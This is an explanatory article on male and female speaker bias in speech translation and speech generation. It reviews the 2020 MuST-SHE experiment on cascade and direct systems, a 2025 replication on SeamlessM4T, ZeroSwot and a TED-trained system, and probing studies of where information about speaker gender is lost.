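# Male and Female Voices in Speech Translation and Speech Generation: Reported Biases and Whether They Replicate

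## How a speaker's voice can affect translated and generated speech

Speech translation is the automatic translation of spoken language into text or, in speech-to-speech translation, into speech. Speech generation is the production of artificial speech. It includes text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which read text aloud in a preset voice or one copied from a recording, and speech LLMs, large language models that take audio as input and answer in text, speech or both. Dubbing, live translation through earphones and voice assistants use these technologies.

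Pitch, resonance and manner of speaking differ on average between men and women, and software can detect these differences in a recording, much as listeners do. Since 2020, researchers have published experiments in which translation and speech-generation systems treated male and female speakers differently. The experiments measured several separate things, on systems that handle the voice in very different ways.

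### Where the voice gets lost

The oldest design is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a text translation program translates the transcript. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, point out that even a perfect transcript leaves out the speaker's voice. The translation program never receives the audio, so developers have to supply the missing information separately, for instance by labelling the speaker as a woman. Cascades have survived because engineers can combine the best recogniser with the best translator, and both tasks have plenty of training data. In the evaluation campaigns of 2018 and 2019, they still led by less than two points of BLEU, a score of word overlap with a human translation.

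A direct system turns audio into translated text without producing a transcript in between. An encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder writes the translation piece by piece, using those vectors and the words it has already produced. The vectors can retain information about the speaker's voice, but this isn't guaranteed.

Speech+MT systems join a ready-made speech encoder to a ready-made text translation model. The two use different kinds of vectors, so a module called an adapter compresses the audio vectors and maps them into the form the translation model expects. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to guess the speaker's gender from the vectors at different points in such systems. The guesses were much worse after the adapter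 than before it in both of the speech+MT systems they examined. With respect to speaker gender, a speech+MT system can therefore end up close to a cascade, even though it contains no transcript.

Speech LLMs have a similar construction, with a large language model in place of the translation model. Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Translation with Speech Foundation Models and Large Language Models*, compared nine early systems of this type and found five recurring parts:

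1. a speech encoder;
2. a length adapter, which shortens the sequence because the cost of running the language model grows with the square of its input length;
3. a modality adapter, which maps the result into the language model's own vectors;
4. a mixer, which splices in the written instruction ("Translate the audio from English to Italian");
5. the language model itself.

The shortening methods ranged from averaging neighbouring vectors to randomly discarding 75% of them. Information about the speaker's voice could be lost at the encoder or at either adapter.

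When the output is also speech, the speaker's voice matters both as a clue for choosing words and as a sound to reproduce. A speech-to-speech cascade loses the voice at its first step, but the TTS system at the end can clone it from the original recording. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, evaluated 1,248 combinations of model and language and found that cascades preserved the speaker's voice better than end-to-end models, while translation quality was about equal. But the cloning happens after the words are fixed, so a cascade can accurately reproduce a woman's voice while referring to her in masculine forms throughout.

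Direct speech-to-speech translation skips the text stage and generates either a spectrogram (a map of sound energy over time and frequency) or a string of discrete sound units. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists better preservation of the speaker's characteristics as one motive for the approach. Many speech LLMs do not preserve these characteristics. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested five models that each answer in one fixed voice, whoever is talking. These models take in the speaker's voice directly, so it can affect the content of their answers but not the voice they answer in.

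Plain TTS has no input speaker. Usually the user picks a preset voice or supplies a sample to copy. If the user does neither, some systems supply a voice, and only the text and chance can affect whether it is a man's or a woman's. Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025) studied this case in *Who Gets the Mic?*, using Bark, a TTS model from the company Suno.

### One English sentence, two Italian ones

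The English sentence "I was born in Mumbai", shortened from an example that Bentivogli and colleagues use, is the same for every speaker. In Italian, a woman says "Sono nata a Mumbai" and a man says "Sono nato a Mumbai", because the participle agrees in gender with the speaker. An Italian translation that keeps this construction has to use either the feminine or the masculine form.

In a cascade, the recogniser writes "I was born in Mumbai" whether the speaker is a man or a woman. With no other context, the translation program produces the same Italian for both, which has the wrong gender for one of them. This is usually the woman, since systems tend to use masculine forms when the text does not indicate gender, a tendency researchers call the masculine default. A direct system receives the audio, so it can at least use the speaker's voice as a cue.

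"Born" is a speaker-referring word here, meaning that it describes the person talking and is neutral in English but masculine or feminine in the target language. The voice is a useful clue only for words like this, and only when the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. "As a woman, I have never been there" states it directly. In "she is a good teacher", the speaker's voice is irrelevant, and a system that relied on it would be wrong half the time.

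Linguists call Italian, French and Spanish grammatical-gender languages and English a natural-gender language. English marks gender mainly in "he" and "she" and in a few nouns such as "actress". Even closely related languages differ in how often they mark the speaker's gender. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the Italian translation marks two words as feminine ("nata e cresciuta") and the French only one ("Je suis née et j'ai grandi"). Standard French also pronounces "née" and "né" alike, so listeners would not notice the wrong form in a spoken translation. Spanish would normally use "nací", which has no gender. Mandarin has no grammatical gender, and its words for "he" and "she" are written differently but pronounced the same.

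### Five faults under one name

"Gender bias" is a loose term. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) complain that technical papers often don't say what harm they mean or who is harmed. In research on translated and generated speech, the term covers at least five faults.

1. Wrong gender forms for the speaker, such as "sono nato" for a woman. Testers mark the gendered words in a human translation and compute two figures. Coverage is the share of marked words that the system produces in either gender, and gender accuracy is the share of those covered words that have the right gender. If a text has 100 marked words and the system produces 60 of them, 45 correctly, coverage is 60% and gender accuracy 75%.
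2. Lower overall quality, meaning that women's speech comes out with more mistranslations of every sort. Testers compare average scores for men and women on BLEU or on COMET, a score from a model trained on human ratings.
3. A stereotyped choice of output voice, for instance a TTS system that reads a nurse's lines in a woman's voice and a mechanic's in a man's when the user has asked for neither.
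4. A poorer voice copy. The cloned voices of one sex resemble their originals less, sound less natural or are harder to understand.
5. A wrong judgement of who is speaking, as when a speech LLM summarises a man's recording and writes "she".

The evidence suggests that a system with one of these faults does not necessarily have the others. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, took 1,612 pairs of translations in which only one of each pair had gender forms that fitted the speaker, and checked which one automatic quality metrics scored higher. COMETKiwi, a widely used relative of COMET that needs no human translation for comparison, scored the correct version higher only 55 to 62% of the time, depending on the language, where chance would give 50%. A good score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the gender forms are right. Fucci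 and colleagues compared three systems and found that the one with the lowest COMET score had the highest gender accuracy.

A speech model can also show gender bias in its judgement of a speaker without showing it in its output voice. Liu and colleagues had five speech LLMs repeat or rework recordings on stereotypically masculine or feminine topics, and the sound of the output did not shift towards the stereotype. When asked for the speaker's gender, however, the same models gave answers that followed the topic's stereotype. Measuring only the output voice would have missed this bias in all five models, and that measure could hardly detect bias in a model with a fixed voice.

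Whether a gap between male and female voices appears can depend on the metric, even for the same type of fault. *RVCBench* (2026), a voice-cloning benchmark, found that male voices did better with almost all models on mel-cepstral distortion, which measures the acoustic distance between the generated and real recordings. Speaker similarity and word accuracy were about the same for both sexes.

The faults also cause different kinds of harm. Lin and colleagues distinguish unequal service, which includes bad translations and bad voice clones, from stereotyping and from erasure, and they class misgendering as erasure. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, would count misgendering as both erasure and unequal service, since it makes women invisible in the text and leaves them to correct it.

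### Who counts as a male or a female speaker

All of these measurements need a label for each voice, and there are four common ways to get one.

The most laborious way to label speakers by gender is to look them up. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues labelled the speakers in MuST-C, a large collection of translated TED talks, using the pronouns in each speaker's description on the TED website. They counted 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women. They decided against software that guesses gender from pitch because it confuses women with children and mislabels some transgender speakers. They also stress that the pronouns a person accepts are not quite the same as that person's gender identity.

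Self-reporting gender is simpler when the speakers are volunteers. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated recordings, asks donors for their gender. Its 2021 English release had two options, and the early 2024 release added "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say".

A synthetic voice's gender label is the gender its manufacturer designed it to have. Liu and colleagues used one male and one female TTS voice per language and ran all 180 recordings through two automatic classifiers, neither of which contradicted the intended gender for any recording. Misgendering in such a test means a mismatch with the voice's intended gender, not with a real person's pronouns.

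A study can also rely on a classifier alone to label voices as male or female, which is hard to avoid when the voices are machine-generated. Puhach and colleagues labelled Bark's output this way and also listened to the recordings, because some were garbled or incomplete.

*Beyond the binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024) distinguishes gender (a social category and a person's own sense of identity), sex (biological attributes) and perceived gender (what a listener guesses). Pronouns and self-report relate to gender, while a classifier's labels are a machine's version of perceived gender, so the choice of label can reverse the result of an evaluation. A translation system that always followed vocal cues would score perfectly against a classifier's labels but would misgender everyone whose voice suggests the wrong pronoun. Fucci and colleagues name transgender people, children and people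 with vocal impairments as the groups at risk, so they do not recommend that systems rely on the voice, even though doing so raises accuracy on the test.

Nearly every study uses only two gender categories. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on speech and gender or sex from Interspeech, a large annual speech conference, and found that 86% treated gender as binary and 73.8% never defined it. One reason is a shortage of recordings of speakers outside those categories. MuST-C included a few speakers with the pronoun "they", but Gaido and colleagues left them out of training because there were so few and because the human translations had no neutral wording for them. The test format also requires two categories, because it compares each correct translation with a copy in which the genders are swapped.

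This leaves out non-binary speakers and translations that don't mark the speaker's gender. For example, "La mia città natale è Mumbai" ("my home town is Mumbai") is decent Italian, but it would count as a missing word in the coverage figure.

### Reproduction and replication

One way to test whether a reported gap is real is to see if it can be found again, through reproduction or replication. Different fields use these two terms in opposite senses. In one convention, reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data, and replication means reaching the same finding with new data and possibly new methods. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces this convention to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his Stanford students to organize their work so that colleagues could regenerate every figure with a single command.

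A 2009 machine-learning workshop paper swapped the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable", and others followed it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose journals award badges to papers with checkable results, also adopted the swapped meanings in 2016. In 2020, ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced that the society was switching them back. Under the current rules in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials it develops itself.

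In a small reproduction within their study, Koudounas and colleagues ran SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, and got BLEU scores within 0.8 points of those in the original report for every language. This is reassuring about the software, but only a replication could show whether a gap between men and women in SeamlessM4T would also appear in another model.

A gap can fail to replicate for several reasons, and not all of them count against the original study.

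Another system may handle the voice differently, as the adapters show. Conti and colleagues compared two types of direct model, both trained only on MuST-C, and found that their accuracy on feminine words differed greatly. When a second system gives a different result, the first finding still holds, but only for the model tested.

Some errors in the speaker's gender can appear in one target language but not another. A test using "I was born" could find them in Italian, where a man says "sono nato" and a woman says "sono nata", but not in Spanish, where both say "nací".

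One dataset may contain easier speech than another. Koudounas and colleagues found that a three-stage cascade performed about as well as end-to-end models on one collection of French and Italian recordings but worse on Romance languages in another. They suspect that its good results on the first collection were due more to the recordings than to how well it handles the languages.

Different metrics may be sensitive to different things. For example, the cloned voices differed by sex on acoustic distance but hardly at all on similarity.

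Sometimes an apparent gap arises by chance because a test used too few speakers or too few attempts. Puhach and colleagues had Bark read sentences built around 60 words with masculine or feminine associations, ten times each, and found that 30 of the words leaned clearly towards one sex of voice. When they repeated the test, only ten of those words kept their leaning. The number of voices matters as much as the number of sentences. MuST-SHE, the test set that Bentivogli and colleagues built from TED talks, has 2,136 recorded segments from 273 speakers. Liu and colleagues used one male and one female voice per language, so a raw difference between "men" and "women" might only be a difference between those two voices. They avoided this problem by comparing each voice with itself on different topics.

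## The 2020 MuST-SHE experiment: do systems translate women's words about themselves correctly?

In 2020 Bentivogli and colleagues at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy, ran the first thorough comparison of how cascade and direct systems handle gender. Earlier work had covered only text translation, mostly with invented sentences, such as one about a janitor who dislikes a baker. The group wanted real speech, so they built their test set, MuST-SHE, from TED talks.

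### What the test contains

Few sentences in a talk require a translator to mark anyone's gender, so the group had to search for them. *Gender bias in automatic translation* (Savoldi, 2023), the doctoral thesis of one of the experiment's two lead authors, gives an example. To find feminine Italian forms, the group looked for sentences with "I" and "have" in the English and "sono" followed by a word ending in -ata, -ita or -uta in the Italian. This pattern finds "mi sono sentita", which is "I have felt" when said by a woman. The group also searched for 50 adjectives per language and more than 1,000 English job titles. A linguist then checked the matches by hand and chose a balanced set.

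The resulting set has 1,062 segments for English–Italian and 1,074 for English–French, from 273 speakers, with 696 segments common to both. Each segment consists of a recording, its English transcript and a human translation, and contains at least one English word that is gender-neutral but has to be masculine or feminine in the translation. The translations have 1,940 such words in Italian and 2,010 in French, a little under two per segment. None of these segments were in the training data of the systems in the experiment. The set has since grown, and FBK's *MuST-SHE* page lists 3,367 segments from 295 speakers, including a Spanish part.

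Bentivogli and colleagues sorted the segments by where the information about gender can be found.

- In Category 1, only the voice gives it away. The speakers are talking about themselves, as in "I am a good teacher". There are 560 of these segments for Italian (278 by women, 282 by men) and 612 for French.
- In Category 2, the words give it away, through a pronoun, a name or a noun such as "mom", as in "she is a good teacher". There are 502 for Italian and 462 for French. In about half of them, the speaker's gender differs from that of the person the sentence is about.

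Each human translation comes with a gender-swapped copy. In one Category 2 segment, a woman calls the inventor Dean Kamen "one of the great DIY innovators". The correct French has "l'un des grands innovateurs", and the swapped version has "l'une des grandes innovatrices". The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so only the gender forms can make a system's output resemble one version more than the other. A second linguist swapped the words independently, and the two disagreed in about 11% of cases. All of these disagreements were oversights, which they corrected.

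### The three systems

The group trained the direct system on MuST-C, the collection of translated TED talks, and LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. LibriSpeech has English transcripts but no translations, so they translated the transcripts into Italian and French with the text translation program from their cascade.

The cascade had far more training data. Its recogniser trained on about 900 hours of speech. Its translation program trained on 70 million sentence pairs for Italian and 120 million for French, and then on about 250,000 pairs from MuST-C. Some of these MuST-C pairs contained uncorrected machine transcripts, to prepare the program for imperfect input. This alone raised the BLEU score by more than two points.

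The third system was the same cascade, but the researchers put a "male" or "female" marker in front of each transcript, using labels they had assigned to the speakers by hand. This system still had no access to the voice, but the marker gave it the one fact about the voice that mattered for Category 1. Bentivogli and colleagues treated it as an oracle, a system with correct information that a real product might not have.

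### BLEU against correct and swapped translations

The cascade scored higher than the direct system on ordinary BLEU, with 24.1 against 21.5 for Italian and 32.2 against 27.9 for French. Adding the gender label to the cascade barely changed its scores (23.8 for Italian and 32.2 for French).

The researchers also scored each output against the correct translations and against the swapped ones, then subtracted the second score from the first. A large gap means that the system's gender forms were mostly right. Over the whole test set, the direct system and the plain cascade had the same gaps, 1.8 points for Italian and 2.1 for French.

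The gaps were smaller on segments that needed feminine forms than on those that needed masculine ones. For Italian, the cascade had a gap of 0.8 points on feminine segments and 2.7 on masculine ones, and the direct system had gaps of 0.9 and 2.7. The pattern was the same for French. The output on feminine segments was therefore almost as close to the wrong version as to the right one. The gender label more than tripled the cascade's feminine gap, to 2.6 points in Italian and 3.6 in French, but barely changed overall BLEU.

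These differences are small because BLEU counts all the words and gender-marked words are rare. Even in a test set made to contain them, they account for about 2,000 of roughly 30,000 words. The group therefore also checked each marked word individually.

### Women's and men's words about themselves

In Category 1, both ordinary systems did poorly for women when translating into Italian. The direct system produced 26.7% of the marked words in the correct feminine form and 27.2% in the wrong masculine form. The cascade got 15.9% right and 34.5% wrong. For men, the direct system got 46.3% right and 6.8% wrong, and the cascade got 40.0% right and 12.0% wrong.

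In each case, roughly half the words are in neither figure, because the system produced a different word or none at all. This makes the raw shares hard to interpret. Suppose the human translation has "stata", the feminine of "been". Counting only correct matches treats a system that writes "stato", which is a gender error, the same as one that writes "andata" ("gone"), which is a different word with the right gender.

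In December 2020 Gaido and colleagues, also at FBK, separated them by introducing coverage and gender accuracy, the two measures that later studies use.

In the direct Italian system, 26.7% of women's words appeared in the correct form and 27.2% in the wrong form. Coverage is the sum, 53.9%, and gender accuracy is the correct share of that, 26.7 ÷ 53.9, or about 50%. A system with accuracy below 50% writes the wrong gender more often than the right one. We did the same calculation for every Category 1 result in the table. The accuracy columns do not appear in the 2020 paper and are slightly approximate, because the original scoring checked correct and swapped words separately, so an output that contained both "stato" and "stata" could count twice.

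| Target language | System | Women: correct / wrong (%) | Women: gender accuracy | Men: correct / wrong (%) | Men: gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Direct | 26.7 / 27.2 | 50% | 46.3 / 6.8 | 87% |
| Italian | Cascade | 15.9 / 34.5 | 32% | 40.0 / 12.0 | 77% |
| Italian | Cascade with label | 43.0 / 10.4 | 81% | 48.5 / 2.9 | 94% |
| French | Direct | 25.4 / 29.5 | 46% | 48.0 / 7.7 | 86% |
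| French | Cascade | 20.4 / 37.5 | 35% | 49.1 / 13.0 | 79% |
| French | Cascade with label | 53.7 / 7.0 | 88% | 55.4 / 4.3 | 93% |

Coverage is between 50% and 62% throughout, and within each system it differs by at most about four points between women and men, so the accuracy figures are based on similar fractions of the two groups' words. Savoldi later checked the 2020 findings using the newer measure and reports that they hold.

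### Why the cascade fails women without access to their voices

The cascade's errors come from the masculine default. Its translation program receives only text, so it writes much the same thing whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The table shows this in how often each system wrote masculine forms, whether correct or not. The Italian cascade did so for 77% of the covered words when the speaker was a man and 68% when the speaker was a woman.

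The remaining 8-point difference must come from the transcripts, because the translation program receives nothing else. Women and men talk about somewhat different things, and some topics or job titles presumably make the program more likely to choose feminine forms.

The masculine default comes from the training data. In the English–Italian part of MuST-C, Gaido and colleagues counted 316 hours of speech by men and 136 by women. When a sentence gives no hint of gender, a system that picks the likelier form will choose the masculine nearly every time, even though men account for only about 70% of the hours.

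The direct system's output varied far more with the speaker's gender than the cascade's did. In Italian, it wrote masculine forms for 87% of men's covered words and 50% of women's, a difference of 37 points, compared with 8 for the cascade. In French, the difference was 32 points, compared with 14 for the cascade. This is the experiment's best evidence that the direct system used the speaker's voice.

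The system made only partial use of the speaker's voice, however, since half of women's words still came out masculine. Bentivogli and colleagues point to the system's audio input, a standard compact summary of the sound spectrum that earlier research had found poorly suited to recognising gender. The audiobook data may also have contributed. Its translations were written by a text program with no access to the voice, so a woman reading "I was tired" would often have been paired with a masculine Italian sentence.

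The gap between the direct system and the cascade is harder to interpret than the gap between women and men. The two systems differed in both training data and access to the audio, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Training data does matter. A stronger direct system that Gaido and colleagues built later that year had a gender accuracy of only about 34% on women's words in Italian, close to the cascade's.

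The number of words is also modest. Savoldi counts 401 feminine words in the Italian part of Category 1 and 424 in the French. About half are covered, so each accuracy figure for women rests on somewhat more than 200 words and has a margin of error of about seven points either way, by a rough calculation. The true uncertainty is larger, because words in the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together. The gaps of 38 to 45 points between men and women in the ordinary systems are far larger than this margin. The direct system's lead over the cascade on women's words is fairly safe in Italian, at 18 points, but less so in French, at 11.

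Labeling the speaker's gender helped more than access to the voice did. With the label, and no other change to the system, the Italian cascade's accuracy on women's words rose from 32% to 81%. It was still more accurate for men, at 94%, so the masculine default persisted to some extent despite the explicit label. Such labels became one of the main proposed remedies.

### When the sentence itself reveals the gender

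The ranking changes in Category 2, where the cascade did better than the direct system on feminine forms. In Italian, the cascade got 48.9% of these words right and 15.7% wrong, while the direct system got 40.6% right and 20.5% wrong. Converted in the same way as before, gender accuracy was 76% for the cascade and 66% for the direct system. In French, it was 78% and 69%. The cascade's gap between feminine and masculine forms was only 7 points in Italian and 1 point in French.

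In "My mom is also a great friend of mine", "mom" settles the gender of "friend", and a speech recogniser transcribes it like any other word. The translation program then has to connect the two words, which it does better with more training text. The cascade's program was trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the direct system on a small fraction of that. The direct system was therefore worse at picking up clues from the sentence, and Bentivogli and colleagues attribute its weaker feminine results mainly to this.

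They also suggest that the speaker's voice itself caused errors. When a man talks about his mother's friends, a system that has learned to associate low voices with masculine endings may wrongly use those endings for the friends. The labelled cascade might have had a similar problem, because it received the speaker's gender even when the sentence was about someone else. They note that the label made the cascade slightly worse in Category 2.

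The evidence for this interference is thin. The label lowered the difference between correct and wrong words in three of the four comparisons, by less than two points each time, and raised it in the fourth, Italian masculine forms. The labelled and unlabelled cascades have practically the same gender accuracy. A better test would compare segments where the speaker and the person described have the same gender with segments where they don't, but the published results don't divide Category 2 this way.

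Category 2 also explains why the direct system doesn't lead overall in both languages. Over all marked words, correct minus wrong was 26.9 points for the direct system and 23.6 for the cascade in Italian, and 27.0 for the direct system and 29.1 for the cascade in French. These overall scores depend on the mix of the two categories, which the researchers chose.

### Words the measure can't score

Because the measure ignores nearly half of the marked words, the published accuracy could be misleading. It would be too high if systems got the gender wrong more often in the unscored words than in the scored ones, and too low if they got it wrong less often. Researchers have since checked unscored words by hand, but only in the output of systems other than the three from 2020.

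Gaido and colleagues looked at 100 segments per language from three of their direct systems. About a third of the unscored cases were plain mistranslations. In one French example, "when I was a kid" became "quand j'ai été tuée" ("when I was killed"). The rest were fluent and had the right meaning, but didn't use the exact word from the human translation. For a woman's "I was elected", two of the systems wrote "fui selezionata" ("I was selected") where the human translator had "sono stata eletta", so the correct gender wasn't counted in the score.

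Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, carried out a much larger check. They trained two small direct systems on MuST-C alone, identical except that one built its translations from single letters and the other from longer word fragments. Linguists then read all of the more than 5,000 marked words in Italian, French and Spanish that the automatic measure had missed. They sorted these into mistranslations, acceptable omissions, and rewordings with the correct gender, the wrong gender or no gender.

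The letter-based system had the higher automatic score for gender accuracy, and the manual check found that it also produced more rewordings with acceptable gender. Savoldi and colleagues conclude from this agreement that the automatic score is reliable, but they confirmed only the ranking of the two systems. Their published breakdown of the unscored words is by system, not by gender, so it doesn't directly show whether the gap between feminine and masculine forms is the same size among those words.

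Fucci and colleagues later checked the uncovered words by hand for Italian, treating men and women separately. When they added these words to the automatic count, accuracy stayed largely the same. The measure is therefore probably sound for comparing how well systems serve men and women, even though it discards a good deal of information. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), from a different group, uses the same two quantities on MuST-SHE.

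All the systems that Savoldi and colleagues examined also produced many gender-neutral rewordings, which the measure counts as missing words. For "I felt really good", the human translator wrote "je me suis senti vraiment bien", where the participle "senti" shows that the speaker is a man. One system wrote "je me sentais vraiment bien", which doesn't show the speaker's gender. Changing a verb's tense can often remove the gender marking in this way, and the automatic measure covered as few as 32% of verbs. If a system usually avoided gender like this, its gender accuracy would describe only the few words that it did mark for gender.

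### TED talks and two genders

Every segment comes from a TED talk. The speakers are practised, they speak English well, and the recordings are clean. The direct system had also trained on other TED talks, which should have helped it. The experiment did not test the systems on noisy phone calls or on people interrupting each other.

TED speakers are usually experts who mention their professions, so job words make up about 70% of the marked nouns in MuST-SHE. Savoldi and colleagues found that nouns had by far the widest gender gap. Their two small systems put 16 to 37% of feminine nouns in the correct gender, depending on the language, and 89 to 95% of masculine ones. The gap was smaller for verbs, at 6.6 points in one French system (68.4% against 75.0%). Everyday conversation probably contains fewer job titles and more phrases like "I'm tired" or "I've been there", so the gap there could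 well be smaller.

The mix of marked words also varies between languages. Verbs account for 31% of the marked words in the Italian part of the test but only 5% in the Spanish part, because Spanish verbs rarely agree with the speaker. A system's overall MuST-SHE scores can therefore differ between two languages even if it treats women the same way in both.

The test also leaves out two kinds of sentences that fit neither category. The first kind is about the speaker and someone else together, such as "Camilla and I have now been to other organizations". Italian uses the feminine "siamo state" here only if both are women, so a system would need both the voice and the name to get it right. The second kind mentions people whose gender nothing in the sentence reveals, as in "There was one black professor". Savoldi's group found only 28 sentences of the first kind and 103 of the second in all three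 languages, too few for a proper evaluation, and most of the 103 had masculine translations.

One speaker in the collection uses "they", but the human translators had put that speaker's words about themselves in the masculine. The group judged that these translations did not match the speaker's pronoun, so it removed them from Category 1 and kept only the speaker's sentences about other people.

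## The same test on newer translation systems

In 2025, Fucci and colleagues repeated the MuST-SHE test on three systems that anyone can download. They used only Category 1, the first-person sentences, and had the systems translate them from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Each language had between 551 and 595 recordings, split almost evenly between women and men.

The oldest of the three is a direct system from 2020, trained on the TED talks in MuST-C. The other two are speech+MT systems that build on No Language Left Behind (NLLB), Meta's text translation model. In SeamlessM4T (2023), a speech encoder and an adapter feed a decoder initialized with NLLB's weights, and Meta trained the parts together on speech and text. ZeroSwot's developers (2024) kept NLLB frozen and trained only the speech side, so that its vectors would be close to those NLLB computes from written text.

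### Gender accuracy for women and men

| System | Target language | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | Spanish | 12.1% | 90.6% | 78.5 |
| SeamlessM4T | French | 17.6% | 88.8% | 71.2 |
| SeamlessM4T | Italian | 13.3% | 91.4% | 78.1 |
| ZeroSwot | Spanish | 51.5% | 76.7% | 25.2 |
| ZeroSwot | French | 54.4% | 70.1% | 15.7 |
| ZeroSwot | Italian | 46.2% | 77.9% | 31.7 |
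| TED-trained direct system | Spanish | 81.5% | 90.9% | 9.5 |
| TED-trained direct system | French | 77.7% | 91.3% | 13.7 |
| TED-trained direct system | Italian | 76.4% | 94.5% | 18.0 |

Men's words had the higher gender accuracy in all nine comparisons, but the gap ranged from 9 points to 78. Averaged over the three languages, accuracy for women and men was 14% and 90% in SeamlessM4T, 51% and 75% in ZeroSwot, and 79% and 92% in the direct system. (The paper's text gives the last of these as 87.62%, but the three rows of its own table average 92.25%.)

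The nine tests are not independent, since they involve only three systems and many of the same talks. Still, even the smallest gap is probably too large to be chance, given a couple of hundred scored words each for women and men. Coverage can't explain the gaps either, because it differed by at most five points between women and men within each system and language.

SeamlessM4T did worse for women than the plain cascade of 2020 (32% in Italian and 35% in French). Although SeamlessM4T receives the audio, it used masculine forms for 86% of women's covered words and 90% of men's, so the speaker's gender made almost no difference. The direct system used masculine forms for 21% of women's words and 92% of men's.

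The direct system also translated worst of the three, with an average COMET score of 74.8 on these recordings, against 80.4 for SeamlessM4T and 83.9 for ZeroSwot. ZeroSwot beat SeamlessM4T on both measures, so this isn't a simple trade-off. But a developer who chose by COMET alone would pick ZeroSwot and get masculine forms for about half of the words women use about themselves. A likely reason is that NLLB learned to translate from text, which gives a system a large vocabulary and fluent grammar but contains nothing that links a feminine ending to the sound of a voice.

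### Looking for the speaker's gender inside the models

To find out why the systems differed so much, Fucci and colleagues used probing, a method for checking what information a model's internal vectors contain.

1. Run a recording through the translation model and save the vectors at one point, such as just after the adapter. The translation model itself doesn't change.
2. Pass the saved vectors to a small classifier, called a probe. This one computes a weighted sum of the vectors, which gives a single vector for the whole recording, and outputs "she" or "he".
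3. Train the probe on recordings with known answers. Here these were 5,061 segments from MuST-C, about ten hours of speech.
4. Test the probe on other speakers, in this case those of the MuST-SHE sentences. If it does much better than chance, the vectors contain information about the speaker's gender.

The score is an F1 averaged over the two genders. Random guessing scores about 50 and a perfect probe scores 100. The table shows the averages for the three languages, next to the gender accuracy of the translations for men and women combined.

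| System | Probe score before the adapter | Probe score after the adapter | Gender accuracy, all speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 53.4% |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 62.8% |
| TED-trained direct system | 94.6 (no adapter) | – | 85.6% |

In ZeroSwot, the speaker's gender was easy to recover from the speech encoder's output and hard to recover after the adapter. In SeamlessM4T, the probe already did poorly on the encoder's output, which Fucci and colleagues suspect is due to joint training on speech and text. The adapter removed gender information here too, though less of it was present.

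The weakest probe, applied after SeamlessM4T's adapter, labelled 86 to 90% of the women correctly but only 24 to 32% of the men, so it classified most speakers as "she". Yet the translations from the same vectors were overwhelmingly masculine. SeamlessM4T therefore seems unlikely to be misclassifying women's voices as men's. The vectors contain almost no usable information about the speaker's gender, and the decoder defaults to the masculine.

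Across the three systems and three languages, probe scores and gender accuracy were closely related. A straight line through the nine points accounts for 99% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.99). Fucci and colleagues conclude that translation models probably do use the voice when the information reaches them.

### Why the probes don't settle the cause

The R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine points form three tight clusters, one per system. Within a system, the relationship mostly disappears. In both SeamlessM4T and the direct system, Spanish had the lowest probe score and the highest gender accuracy, although the differences are small. The correlation is effectively a comparison of three systems, which also differ in their training data, encoders and decoders. A decoder trained on text, for example, might not use information about the speaker's voice even if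 the adapter passed on all of it.

The method is also limited because a probe shows only that information is present in the vectors, and that information may never affect the model's output. The paper gives examples from the direct system, where the probe correctly identified a woman but the translation was masculine in 33 cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian. The reverse, a feminine translation for a man whom the probe had identified correctly, happened four times in Spanish, four in French and twice in Italian. In one Italian case, a woman describes herself as "a researcher, a professor and a new parent", and the system wrote "ricercatrice" (feminine) followed by "professore" (masculine). Both words come from the same sentence in the same voice, so the different endings must have something to do with the words. Fucci and colleagues point to stereotypes about professions as one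 cause.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this more directly in a speech LLM, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. The experiments paired recordings with written text that contradicted them, such as a woman's voice with a transcript claiming that the speaker was a man. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the middle of the speech encoder onwards, and the adapter did not remove this information, but the model's answers still followed the text. Blocking the connections through which the false claim influenced the model's open-ended answers reduced the share that followed the text from 100% to 38%. So the model could use the voice information, but the text had outweighed it.

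That experiment is a harder test than MuST-SHE, where the words are neutral and only the masculine default competes with the voice. But it shows that high probe scores don't guarantee correct gender forms. It also shows that some adapters preserve gender information, so the losses in SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot may not occur in every system with an adapter.

The design of the adapter may matter. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2-Audio for speaking style, such as whispering or laughing, and could still recover it after the adapter about 80% of the time, where chance is 14%. They attribute this to the adapter being a single linear layer that maps each vector into a larger space, which rearranges the information without discarding it. The adapters in SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot compress the speech instead. Yet when asked to describe the tone of voice, Qwen2-Audio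 was right only 20% of the time. This is the same pattern that Banerjee and colleagues found, although the test here was of speaking style, not gender.

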